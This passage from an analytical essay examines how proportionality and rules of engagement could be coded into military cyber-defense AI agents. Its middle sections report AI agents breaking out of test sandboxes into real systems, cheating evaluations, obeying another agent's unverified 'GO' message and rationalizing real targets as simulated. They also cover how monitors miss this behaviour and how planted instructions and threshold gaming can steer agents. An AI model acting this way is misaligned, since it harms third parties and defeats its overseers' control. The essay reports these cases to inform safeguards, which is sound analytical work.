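Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the expected hours of lost appointments and lost triage records, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the points for an hour of each. *a* is the expected number of hours without the malware, *v* is the value of one such hour, and *k* is the maximum allowed ratio of harm to advantage.

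Let option D have an 80% chance of stopping the malware for 6 hours, which gives 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 expected hours. At 10 points an hour, the advantage is 48 points. An hour of appointments counts for 1 point. The harm then depends on the triage records:

| Points for an hour of triage records | Harm | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 × 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 15 | 48 |
| 100 | 3 × 1 + 0.6 × 100 = 63 | 48 |

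The advantage is more than three times the harm at 20 points, equal to it at 75, and less than it at 100. The protocol, the commentary and the case law contain no guidance for a programmer on whether to choose a value above or below 75.

Even an agreed weight would not settle the matter, because "excessive" does not mean "greater". Some lawyers think it requires a marked imbalance, which would put *k* above 1. A cautious government might want the harm to stay well below the advantage, which would put it under 1. The choice of *k* changes the point at which D becomes excessive:

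| *k* | Most harm allowed | D is excessive if an hour of triage records is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 points | 15 points |
| 1 | 48 points | 75 points |
| 2 | 96 points | 155 points |

D is acceptable even at the higher weight of 100 when *k* is 2, and excessive even at 20 when *k* is 0.25. The formula also gives no way to distinguish a dispute about the law from a dispute about the war, because doubling *k* has the same effect as doubling *v*. An officer who thinks the convoy is vital and a lawyer who reads "excessive" loosely would make the same change to the program.

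The facts can matter as much as the weights. If the chance of losing the triage records is 14%, the break-even weight with *k* at 1 falls from 75 points to about 27. D's advantage also depends on how much time it adds to option B, which blocks the malware's traffic at the boundary. If B would keep the malware cut off for five of the six hours, D adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 expected hours, worth 8 points. The harm then exceeds D's advantage even at the lower weight. The officer can check the five-hour estimate against the traffic log, which is much easier than deciding what an hour of triage records is worth.

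Multiplying by probabilities follows the minority view among the Tallinn experts. On the majority's all-or-nothing view, the possible loss of the triage records would contribute either nothing or 240 points (12 hours at 20 points an hour), not the 12 points in the table.

### A model trained on past decisions

Instead of using a formula, engineers could train a model on decisions that commanders and their lawyers have already made. They would need many such decisions, the facts known at the time, and some reason to believe the decisions were correct. Military records would be a poor source even if an armed force released them. An approved attack shows that somebody accepted that much harm, but not how much more they would have accepted. Even a thousand approved strikes with no expected civilian harm would not show where the limit is. The most useful examples would be proposals that a lawyer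 talked a commander out of, but these may never have been recorded.

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) asked three groups to read two wartime scenarios and judge how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the groups were 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. The researchers checked whether the answers converged, whether they changed with the facts that ought to matter, and whether bias affected them.

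Unlike the members of the public, the academics and officers responded to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreeing on an answer. Americans and non-Americans also differed widely in how much they agreed among themselves, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. The team had hoped the experts would supply the missing number, which one of the researchers, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, compared to a coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said.

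Officers answering two written scenarios may disagree more than they would in a real operation, where they have colleagues, a legal adviser and a commander whose views they know. Still, an earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their answers varied with the relevant facts but also correlated with their ideology.

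A model trained on such answers could probably learn that an outage is worse for a clinic than for a bookshop, since the experts did react to the right facts. Setting the limit would be harder. If half the experts would accept at most 2 hours of lost triage records and the other half would accept 20, a model that minimizes its average error might settle on 11, a limit none of them gave. A government could instead train the model only on its own officers' answers, which might agree better, but an agent trained on Israeli officers' answers and one trained on American officers' answers could reach different conclusions about the same server.

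### How language models do on such judgments

A language model has already learned from a great deal of legal writing, so users can ask it about a case without first collecting past decisions. Three recent studies tested how models answer such questions.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military texts on the law of war, ROE and professional ethics. The two best models averaged 95.4% and the weakest 81.1%. One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage, and asks for the main constraint. The correct option restates the proportionality rule and adds the duty to take precautions. The other options are that no civilian death is ever acceptable and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can answer this without deciding whether 15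 deaths would be excessive, because Johns and colleagues required every correct answer to follow unambiguously from a clause in the source text. This requirement excludes questions that the texts leave to judgment.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a real decision. It gave nine models 136 situations from wars since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a plan of action. Each model's score was the share of legal constraints its plans respected. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%, while three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without accounting for the special protection hospitals have. The best models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality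 when a plan had several competing aims.

These scores measure agreement with a checklist. Three experts in military law turned each principle into specific items, and a panel of language models used those items to mark the plans. Li and colleagues compared the marking with human experts' verdicts on 27 cases. Five models agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time on average when they used the checklist, and 71.1% when they relied on their own legal judgment. They also judged 20% of the lawful plans unlawful without the checklist, against 6.2% with it. So a language model applies proportionality much more reliably once it has been broken into items. But choosing the items requires a view of what is excessive, and the experts in the earlier survey disagreed about that.

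An agent in the field without a radio link would have to run on nearby computers, probably as a small, compressed model. When Li and colleagues stored the small models' internal numbers with 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory, one model's compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. Even then, a decision usually took longer than 5 seconds. Larger models did worse when information was missing. After the researchers removed 60% of the sentences from each scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's score for overall decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.52. When the missing sentences described nearby civilians and the remaining ones gave troop numbers, models often compared only the troop numbers. An agent that sees the rented server only as an address is in a similar position. Asking the models to reason in writing first raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, partly because they then listed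 the legal limits before choosing. That should help an agent, but only if it knows about the clinic.

Drinkall measured the civilian harm expected from the strikes that models choose when given no limit on it. He ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or LLaMA 3.1 played the governments involved, and he assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to each strike they could choose. Strikes on civilian or shared targets averaged 28.4 expected deaths for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. The average across all models rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The figures show that each model behaves as if it had a weight for civilian lives, and that these weights, which nobody chose, differ between models. They do not show that a given strike was disproportionate, because Drinkall did not weigh the deaths against any military advantage, and a rising toll could reflect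 rising stakes.

Developers have released stronger models since all three studies, and these models would probably do better on the parts with a known answer. A better score would not show that a model gave the right weight to an hour of triage records, because there is no known correct weight to check against.

### The argument that no program can do it

The case against writing proportionality as a program rests on three premises:

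1. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common scale.
2. No list of relevant facts is ever complete.
3. The judgment has to belong to a person who can answer for it.

Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, describes the lack of a common scale most exactly. He argues that judging civilian losses to be in or out of proportion to a military advantage requires a third element to which both relate. Two lengths, for example, can be in proportion because both are lengths. The programmer has simply assigned the points in the weighted comparison, so they only appear to be such an element.

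Commanders already compare military advantage with civilian harm, as the law requires, but relying on them only moves the problem from the program to the commander. Some of the comparisons an agent has to make, though, don't need a common scale. Margulies gives an example from the law of countermeasures. If a state can get the same benefit with half the harm to civilians by taking a feasible precaution, he regards the avoidable half as excessive. For attacks in war, the duty to take precautions leads to the same choice. Suppose that deleting only the program that controls the malware would stop the malware for as long as flooding the whole server would. If the flood would make the clinic lose more of both appointments and triage records, an agent can reject it without knowing what an hour of either is worth.

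Repairs can also keep the disputed weight from affecting the decision. Margulies would count a quick repair by the attacker as reducing the harm in the proportionality calculation. If the force saved the clinic's records before acting and could get them back to the hosting company in 2 hours instead of 12, the expected losses would fall to 0.5 hours of appointments and 0.1 hours of triage records. Even at 100 points an hour for the triage records, the harm would be 10.5 points against an advantage of 48. Margulies admits that the repair duty is the least practical of his proposals and the furthest from existing law. In a war, the hosting company may well refuse files from the force that has just broken into its server, and he suggests that a neutral organization could pass them on. Even a 2-hour repair would not help a patient who needed the records in the first hour.

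The second premise, that no list of facts is complete, is true of every formula above. If another hospital in the town closed yesterday, the same 12 hours at the clinic would be much worse, but no term in the weighted comparison would change. Critics add that software works better in an orderly setting than on the open internet. Stuxnet's builders could describe its target in advance, but nobody could describe everyone who depends on a shared server that way. Even Margulies, who favors autonomous responses, warns that such systems lack contextual judgment and that a small change in their inputs can greatly change what they do.

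Zurek, Kwik and van Engers reject the conclusion that these principles can't be built into software. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023) starts from the targeting cycle, the series of assessments commanders make before they assign a force to a target, and sets out the legal tests and variables that a lawful targeting system would need. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), an earlier conference paper on the same problem, presents a formal model and an experimental check of it. This work is useful because it replaces a general doubt with a list of values that somebody has to provide, and a drafter can see which come from a sensor, which from a report, and which are judgments. But an experiment on such a model can show only that the system applies its tests consistently, not that the value given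 to an hour of triage records is right. Zurek and colleagues also leave it to military judgment whether a force should hand these tasks to a machine at all.

A language model can use information about the other hospital without a special field for it, which partly answers the objection about incomplete lists. But the model must first receive that information, and the WARBENCH results suggest that it may not notice when an important fact is missing. Human officers also overlook things, but an officer who had never asked who else used the server could at least be told to find out.

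Lawyers disagree most openly about whether a person must make the judgment. Drinkall quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli's view that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". On this view, a machine can neither comply with the proportionality rule nor break it, and a person has to make the decision that the rule governs. Eric Talbot Jensen, in another chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga, argues that the rules on precautions require a particular analysis but don't require a human to do it. He expects that autonomous systems may one day do it at least as well as people. The two positions are closer than they seem, because even if a program does the analysis, a person chose its weights and put it into use, and the law can hold that person responsible for those choices.

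This is also the best argument for writing the weights down. An officer who approves D on instinct also gives the clinic's triage records a weight, but nobody can see it, and he may not know it himself. If the minister signs an order that values an hour of triage records at 100 points, a doctor or a member of parliament can object to the number. Margulies wants reviewers to work out, after something goes wrong, what change would have made the agent decide differently. With a weighted comparison and *k* at 1, they can solve for the answer, which for D is 75 points. They would have to run a trained model repeatedly with altered inputs to find it.

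The disagreement among experts weakens the claim that human judgment is a reliable standard which machines fail to meet. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the survey, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance at all. But if people can't agree on the weight, a program that picks one makes every copy of the agent give the same answer without making that answer right. Since nobody can agree on the number, Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would look at what a force did to examine the likely harm before the attack and how it investigated the harm afterwards. A policy gate can enforce many of these steps. The entry for D already has to record who checked the server's other users and when, and the gate could also require a list of the alternatives the officer considered.

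A gate can use the weighted comparison in a similar way, as long as it never treats the result as permission. The government would set a range for each disputed weight instead of a single value:

```
triage records:   20 to 100 points an hour
refuse if:        harm is greater than advantage at every weight in the range
otherwise:        send to the officer, with the break-even weight
```

This rule would refuse some attacks that a loose reading of "excessive" allows, and a government is free to make its ROE that strict. For option D, the harm ranges from 15 to 63 points and the advantage is 48, so the gate would send the case to the officer. He would learn that the answer depends on whether an hour of the clinic's triage records is worth more than seven and a half hours without the malware. If option B already covers five of the six hours, the advantage of D falls to 8 points, below the lowest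 harm estimate, and the gate can refuse D without consulting him.

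## Whether agents keep to the rules they are given

A policy gate can refuse option D, disabling the rented server, only if the agent sends its actions through the gate. In 2026 agents from three leading AI companies broke into outside organizations' systems during tests that their developers believed were sealed off. An agent can cross a line its commander cares about for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

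| What went wrong | Example on the logistics network | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was wrong | The inventory lists a supplier's computer as the army's own, so the agent isolates it | Correct the inventory |
| The agent misread the rule | The agent must keep a dispatch terminal running at each depot, and counts one that has no network connection | Clearer wording, and tests |
| The agent pursued its task past the rule | The agent knows the rented server is off limits but enters it to see where the malware will spread next | Training, and a gate |
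| An opponent induced the breach | An intruder writes a false approval from the watch officer into a log file | Accept approvals only through a channel the intruder cannot write to |

Baldoni (2026) writes in *Fighting AI with AI* that investigators will have to work out whether someone ordered the harm an agent caused, the agent acted unexpectedly, or it malfunctioned or was hijacked. An outsider can't easily tell these causes apart. If an agent took a clinic's records offline, for example, the clinic would see only that the records were unavailable.

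### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI had given them no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. They got around both limits through an internal service for installing software, then searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

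Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents only after an alert on July 19, eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

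OpenAI blames four habits: cheating to get a better score, refusing to give up on tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right flag, which they had obtained by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

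This was mostly a case of agents continuing a task past a limit they had recognized. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but continued in order to get the solution. Other agents refused to take part in the attack.

For drafters of ROE, the most worrying episode involved an agent that had stopped, noting that its instructions covered the test software and not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and proceeded. It treated permission as necessary but did not check whether the sender could give it. An order to ask before acting outside the network must therefore also specify whom to ask and how the agent can verify that an answer is genuine.

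### Anthropic's review

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models had entered the systems of three real organizations during these tests. Their task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access and put no limits on where they could look. But the internet was open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

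Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. On that reading, the fault was in the instructions, which contained a false statement and left out the scope. After a closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

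The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 saw that it had reached a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. When researchers paused the run and asked the model whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that it had no authorization.

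In a worse case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it, while repeatedly stating that everything around it was simulated. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same model, which rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognize signs that the systems were real, so clearer signs alone might not have stopped it.

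In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the stop command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a machine that belonged to someone else. Anthropic also tested whether a working exit would have changed the behavior of an internal research model whose target had shut down. When the instructions offered a way to quit without penalty, the model quit within four turns in every replay that began when it lost its target. Every order to an agent should probably include the option to report that it cannot do the task.

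### Meta and the Medicare portal

Meta's incident came to light in early August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 was attempting a similar flag-finding exercise when it broke into an outside organization's systems, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access, and that Irregular said it was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Because of the shared problem, the Anthropic and Meta incidents are not independent evidence of how often tests give models unintended internet access, but they do show that models from two developers behaved alike once they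 had it.

In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A defender whose agent strayed into the clinic's server might face the same complaint if it reported the intrusion late, even if no patient was harmed.

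### What it means that no Army agent has strayed

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which chose what to examine and when to publish. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and had confirmed it only after a Reuters report.

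Lt. Gen. Eubank's statement that none of Army Cyber Command's agents "have strayed to this point" has the same weakness. In *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, he credits a "tight framework" in which each agent starts with basic tasks and few permissions. This framework is a good reason to expect fewer breaches than in an open-ended hacking test. But OpenAI could have said the same in good faith on July 15, and Anthropic could have said it for months after January.

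A clean record is also weak evidence about rare failures. Anthropic's first review found six runs that had entered outside systems, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, an organization that had run 10,000 tasks would have about a 65% chance of seeing no breach. The Army's tasks are different and its true rate may be far lower, but a report of no breaches is of little use unless it includes the number of tasks and how they were checked.

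A monitor's results can depend heavily on whether it reads the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning had led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Reasoning can also help, as OpenAI found that its own monitor, which reads it, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. An inspector reviewing a defense agent's work should probably look at its actions before reading its reasoning.

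### How often agents stay inside a boundary

The best-known of Anthropic's several published measurements come from a test of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where the model could get at credentials and files from outside. Mythos 5.2 used them in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the 3.1% rate applied independently to every such opportunity, an agent that met 100 of them would have a 96% chance of using at least one.

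Anthropic's study of the incidents includes three more tests, all in simulated environments:

| Test | What counted as a breach | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flag that the model can reach only by going out of scope | A severely harmful act, such as breaking into a third party's system | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| An ordinary computing task that the model cannot finish inside its sandbox | An attempt to get out | 59% | 15% | 0% |
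| A simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident | Attacking the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 scores from 0 to 82% depending on the test, so no single rate describes how well it keeps to its limits. Results also depend on the instructions and software around the model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the ones that ship with ChatGPT. The program that ran Anthropic's tests was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, which probably made such behavior more frequent. A commander needs figures for his own agent, tested with its actual orders and tools on tasks like the ones it will do.

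One of Anthropic's experiments bears directly on how to give orders. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The effect faded quickly:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

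The incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and this one had almost 1,900 actions. By the end, an order at the top of the instructions would be very far back in the agent's context. The model in these replays was already on a harmful course, so an agent that had the rule from the start might do better. Still, repeating the relevant ROE measure just before every action outside the network adds almost no overhead.

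The wording of an order also matters. In replays of the Opus 4.7 run, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time, and adding a record showing the company had existed for years barely changed this. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. "You have no authority over this server" would probably work better than "this server is real and a clinic uses it", although a good order would include both.

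### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic also noted that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Other developers have the same problem. Meta reports that the testing firm Apollo Research found a higher rate of test awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before.

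People usually worry that a model will behave well because it thinks someone is watching. The incidents point to the opposite danger too, that a model will take risks because it thinks nothing is real. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test scenarios but only 20% of real ones. The measured rate could then mislead in either direction:

| | Breaches when it suspects a test | Breaches when it does not | Rate measured in testing | Rate in real use |
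|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that is careful when watched | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| A model that is careless in simulations | 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

Anthropic's results look more like the second row. In its flag-finding test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they had written that the environment was simulated, which it was. But Mythos 5 wrote the same thing when it was on the real internet, so the test result is less reassuring than it sounds.

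Armed forces have a particular reason to worry that an agent will mistake a real attack for an exercise. Army Cyber Command's agents practice in a sandbox, and a good sandbox looks as much like the real network as possible. After months of exercises, an agent might reasonably make that mistake. The safest order is to treat every system as real unless the watch officer says otherwise, because it applies equally in exercises and real attacks. An agent that follows this order in training should have no reason to behave differently in a war, and its test results would be easier to trust.

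### How an opponent can use the rules

Everything described so far happened without an adversary present. An adversary who knows a defense agent's rules can plan around them, and even one who doesn't can learn a lot about them by watching how the agent reacts.

An attacker can hide behind systems that the rules protect. If the agent will not touch a server that holds medical records, he can get cheap cover by renting space on it alongside a clinic. In an armed conflict, the law forbids using civilians or medical units as a shield, but one side's violation doesn't release the other from its duties to the civilians. The commander should expect some opponents to hide this way and make sure the defense doesn't depend on reaching the server. In the server case, options A and B (isolating the infected machines and blocking the malware's traffic) work wherever the malware's controller is.

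An intruder can also provoke a response. The rule suggested earlier for option A isolates a machine when its infection score is at least 0.90, up to 50 machines an hour. An intruder who knows the threshold can try to keep his malware's score at 0.89. If he knows the hourly limit, he can use it up by making 50 healthy machines look infected, then spread freely for the rest of the hour. If he did this every hour and nobody reconnected the machines, he would take 1,200 offline in a day, or 12% of a network of 10,000.

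Some of this is easy to fix. Reaching the limit should alert a person as well as stop the agent, and the threshold can vary at random within a range so that an intruder can't stay just below it. But a random threshold makes it harder for an auditor to tell whether the agent followed its orders, unless the agent records the value it used each time. Keeping the rules secret helps for a while, but allies who share the network need to know them too.

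Planted instructions are the hardest attack to prevent, because a cyber defense agent can't avoid reading what intruders write, including file names, log entries and web pages. Meta found Muse Spark susceptible to such attacks when it works as an agent, "like many peer models". Wayne Sok, an Army official working on defensive cyber systems, warned industry more broadly in August that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack, DefenseScoop reported. The "GO" message at Hugging Face worked without any proof of authority, though it wasn't an attack.

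OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. A gate that accepts only digitally signed approvals gives stronger protection, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

A signature check doesn't help against a planted prohibition, though. The notice that made Opus 4.7 back off was text on somebody else's system, and an intruder could put the same notice on an infected army computer to keep the agent away. Telling the agent to ignore all such text would be a mistake, because a label reading "controls patient monitors, do not disconnect" might be true. The agent should treat text it finds as evidence, never as an order, and should pause and ask when the evidence suggests that somebody could get hurt.

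### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The *Tallinn Manual* applies the duty to review to cyber means of warfare. An agent that only isolates its owner's machines would hardly count as a means of warfare, but one that can disable an enemy server probably would. The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, so they do not need the extra testing and senior approval it requires for some armed robots.

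A legal review can establish that an agent has lawful uses and attach conditions to them, such as a ban on self-copying, but it covers only the version the lawyers examined. The usual view is that a weapon needs a new review after a change to its function or effects, but not after a minor change. That test works for a missile with a new fuse, but retraining a model can change how it behaves without changing its list of functions.

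Newer models are not always safer. Anthropic placed several models at the point where its internal research model had begun to attack neighboring systems. The older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, while Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Opus 5 did better than most older models elsewhere. Lawyers who had approved an agent built on Opus 4.6 would not have known that upgrading it to Opus 5 could make it more likely to continue such an attack.

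The Army expects to retrain its agents often, so a full legal review after every change is unrealistic. A workable compromise would be to freeze each version and rerun the same tests after any change to the model, its orders or its tools. Lawyers would review the agent again when the results got worse or it gained a new power.

### Cyber ranges

Those tests would take place on a cyber range, a closed copy of a network where an agent can face simulated intruders without endangering real systems. Engineers can repeat the same attack thousands of times, cut the radio link halfway through, or withdraw a permission and check whether the agent detects the change. They can also measure side effects, but only on systems they have thought to include, which would leave out the clinic unless somebody already knew about it.

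It takes many test runs to show that an agent rarely breaks its rules. If an agent completes 150 runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation, and those runs count only if the test range resembles the real network.

The choice of scenarios matters even more. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing did not lead it to expect misbehavior this serious. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that was unsolvable within its scope and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. A range for testing ROE should therefore include orders that the agent cannot lawfully carry out, approvals from the wrong person, and permissions that expire mid-task.

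The 2026 incidents also show that a model can reach systems outside a test range. Sealing the range more tightly would make that harder, but Irregular maintains that testers need internet access to measure a model's full abilities, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The case for sealing the range is stronger for a defense agent, because its orders confine it to its own network and a convincing imitation of outside networks is enough to show whether it tries to leave.

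### ASIMOV

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to measure more than obedience. In 2024 its ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) gave seven organizations contracts to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The organizations do not build weapons under the program. They generate many variations of a scenario and look at how the difficulty changes, for instance as civilians come closer or information gets worse.

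In the server case, such a benchmark might rate isolating 40 machines as easy and disabling a server shared with a clinic as hard. It might also show where between the two a particular agent becomes unreliable, which would help a commander decide how much to delegate. But scoring an agent's answers in the hard cases requires correct answers, and the surveys of officers and legal experts found no agreement on how much civilian harm is acceptable. Difficulty can be rated without that agreement, and an even split among experts over a scenario is itself a reason to send the decision to a person.

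## Which decisions must stay with people

An order that sends hard cases to a person must also specify what that person does and when. The person can approve each action before the agent takes it, which engineers call having a human in the loop. They can also watch the agent and stop it if it goes wrong (on the loop), or set the rules beforehand and let it act alone (out of the loop).

### Approving, supervising and setting the rules

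Approval gives a person the most control and takes the most time. If the watch officer spent two minutes on each of the 40 infected logistics machines before allowing the agent to isolate it (option A), the last one would stay connected for 80 minutes.

Supervision is faster, but it works only if the action lasts long enough for somebody to interrupt it. An officer could call off an agent that disables the rented server (option D) by flooding it for 24 hours, but deleting the program that controls the malware would be over before he could intervene. Under option C, which sends a clean-up command to infected civilian machines, the agent could work in batches and let the officer check the results after each one.

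Setting the rules beforehand causes no delay during the attack. The officer decides what kinds of action the agent may take but never sees the particular case.

The labels don't always match what people do. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) uses "human in the loop" for weapons that engage only targets a human operator has selected. A guided missile qualifies, although nobody steers it after launch. If an officer enters one server in the policy gate and an agent chooses when to attack it, that agent also has a human in the loop by this definition.

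### What the law of armed conflict requires

Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, limit civilian harm and refrain from excessive attacks. Some lawyers conclude that a person must make each of these decisions. They argue that an agent that picks its own target has decided upon an attack, but that these duties cannot bind it. This fits Marco Sassòli's view that the law addresses only human beings.

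The usual reply is that the commander who configures and releases the agent is the person who planned and decided upon the attack. The protocol sets no maximum time between the decision and its effect. A cruise missile crew decides an hour or more before the missile hits, and a commander who lays a minefield at sea decides before any ship is in sight.

I think the reply works when the commander approves a particular attack, such as deleting one program on one server, because he can then do everything Article 57 requires. But if he approves attacks on "any server that controls malware in our network", he has adopted a policy, and nobody has verified any of the servers the agent will eventually attack.

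The duty to stop an attack, by contrast, does not name who must notice a problem. It requires that an attack be canceled or suspended "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Software can detect some of these problems, for instance by testing whether the clinic's booking page still responds. But problems will mostly go unnoticed if nobody has arranged to look for them, so a decision made in advance needs to include monitoring and a way to stop the attack.

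On this reading, the law requires a person to judge the attack, but that person doesn't have to approve it at the last moment. In peacetime, the rules on sovereignty, countermeasures and necessity bind states and don't specify which official must decide. National law may be stricter. Japan's, for example, requires a commission's approval.

### How long and how widely an advance decision holds

An advance decision rests on facts that change. Suppose the hosting company puts a new customer on each of its servers every 10 days on average, at random times. If an officer's staff have checked *n* servers, the chance that none of them has a new customer after *t* days is

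*e*^(−*nt*/10)

| Time since the check | 1 server | 10 servers | 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.6% | 96% | 66% |
| 1 day | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 week | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero |

Most new customers won't be clinics, so an outdated record isn't necessarily wrong, but the officer can't tell without checking again. On these numbers, approving attacks on one server for a day looks defensible, but approving them on 100 servers for a week almost certainly means attacking machines whose users have changed.

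More frequent checks would help only with changes the agent can observe. It can look for a new name in public certificates every minute, but it can't see that another hospital in town has closed and sent its patients to the clinic. Because of changes like that, the approval needs to expire soon, and an officer needs to ask about them before renewing it.

The Pentagon already applies a similar test to physical weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from its operator. For a cyber agent, a list of network addresses would have to replace the area, because physical distance means little on a network.

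### The US directive and what it leaves out

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the rule does not require manual control. A person can assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon, and then let it operate by itself.

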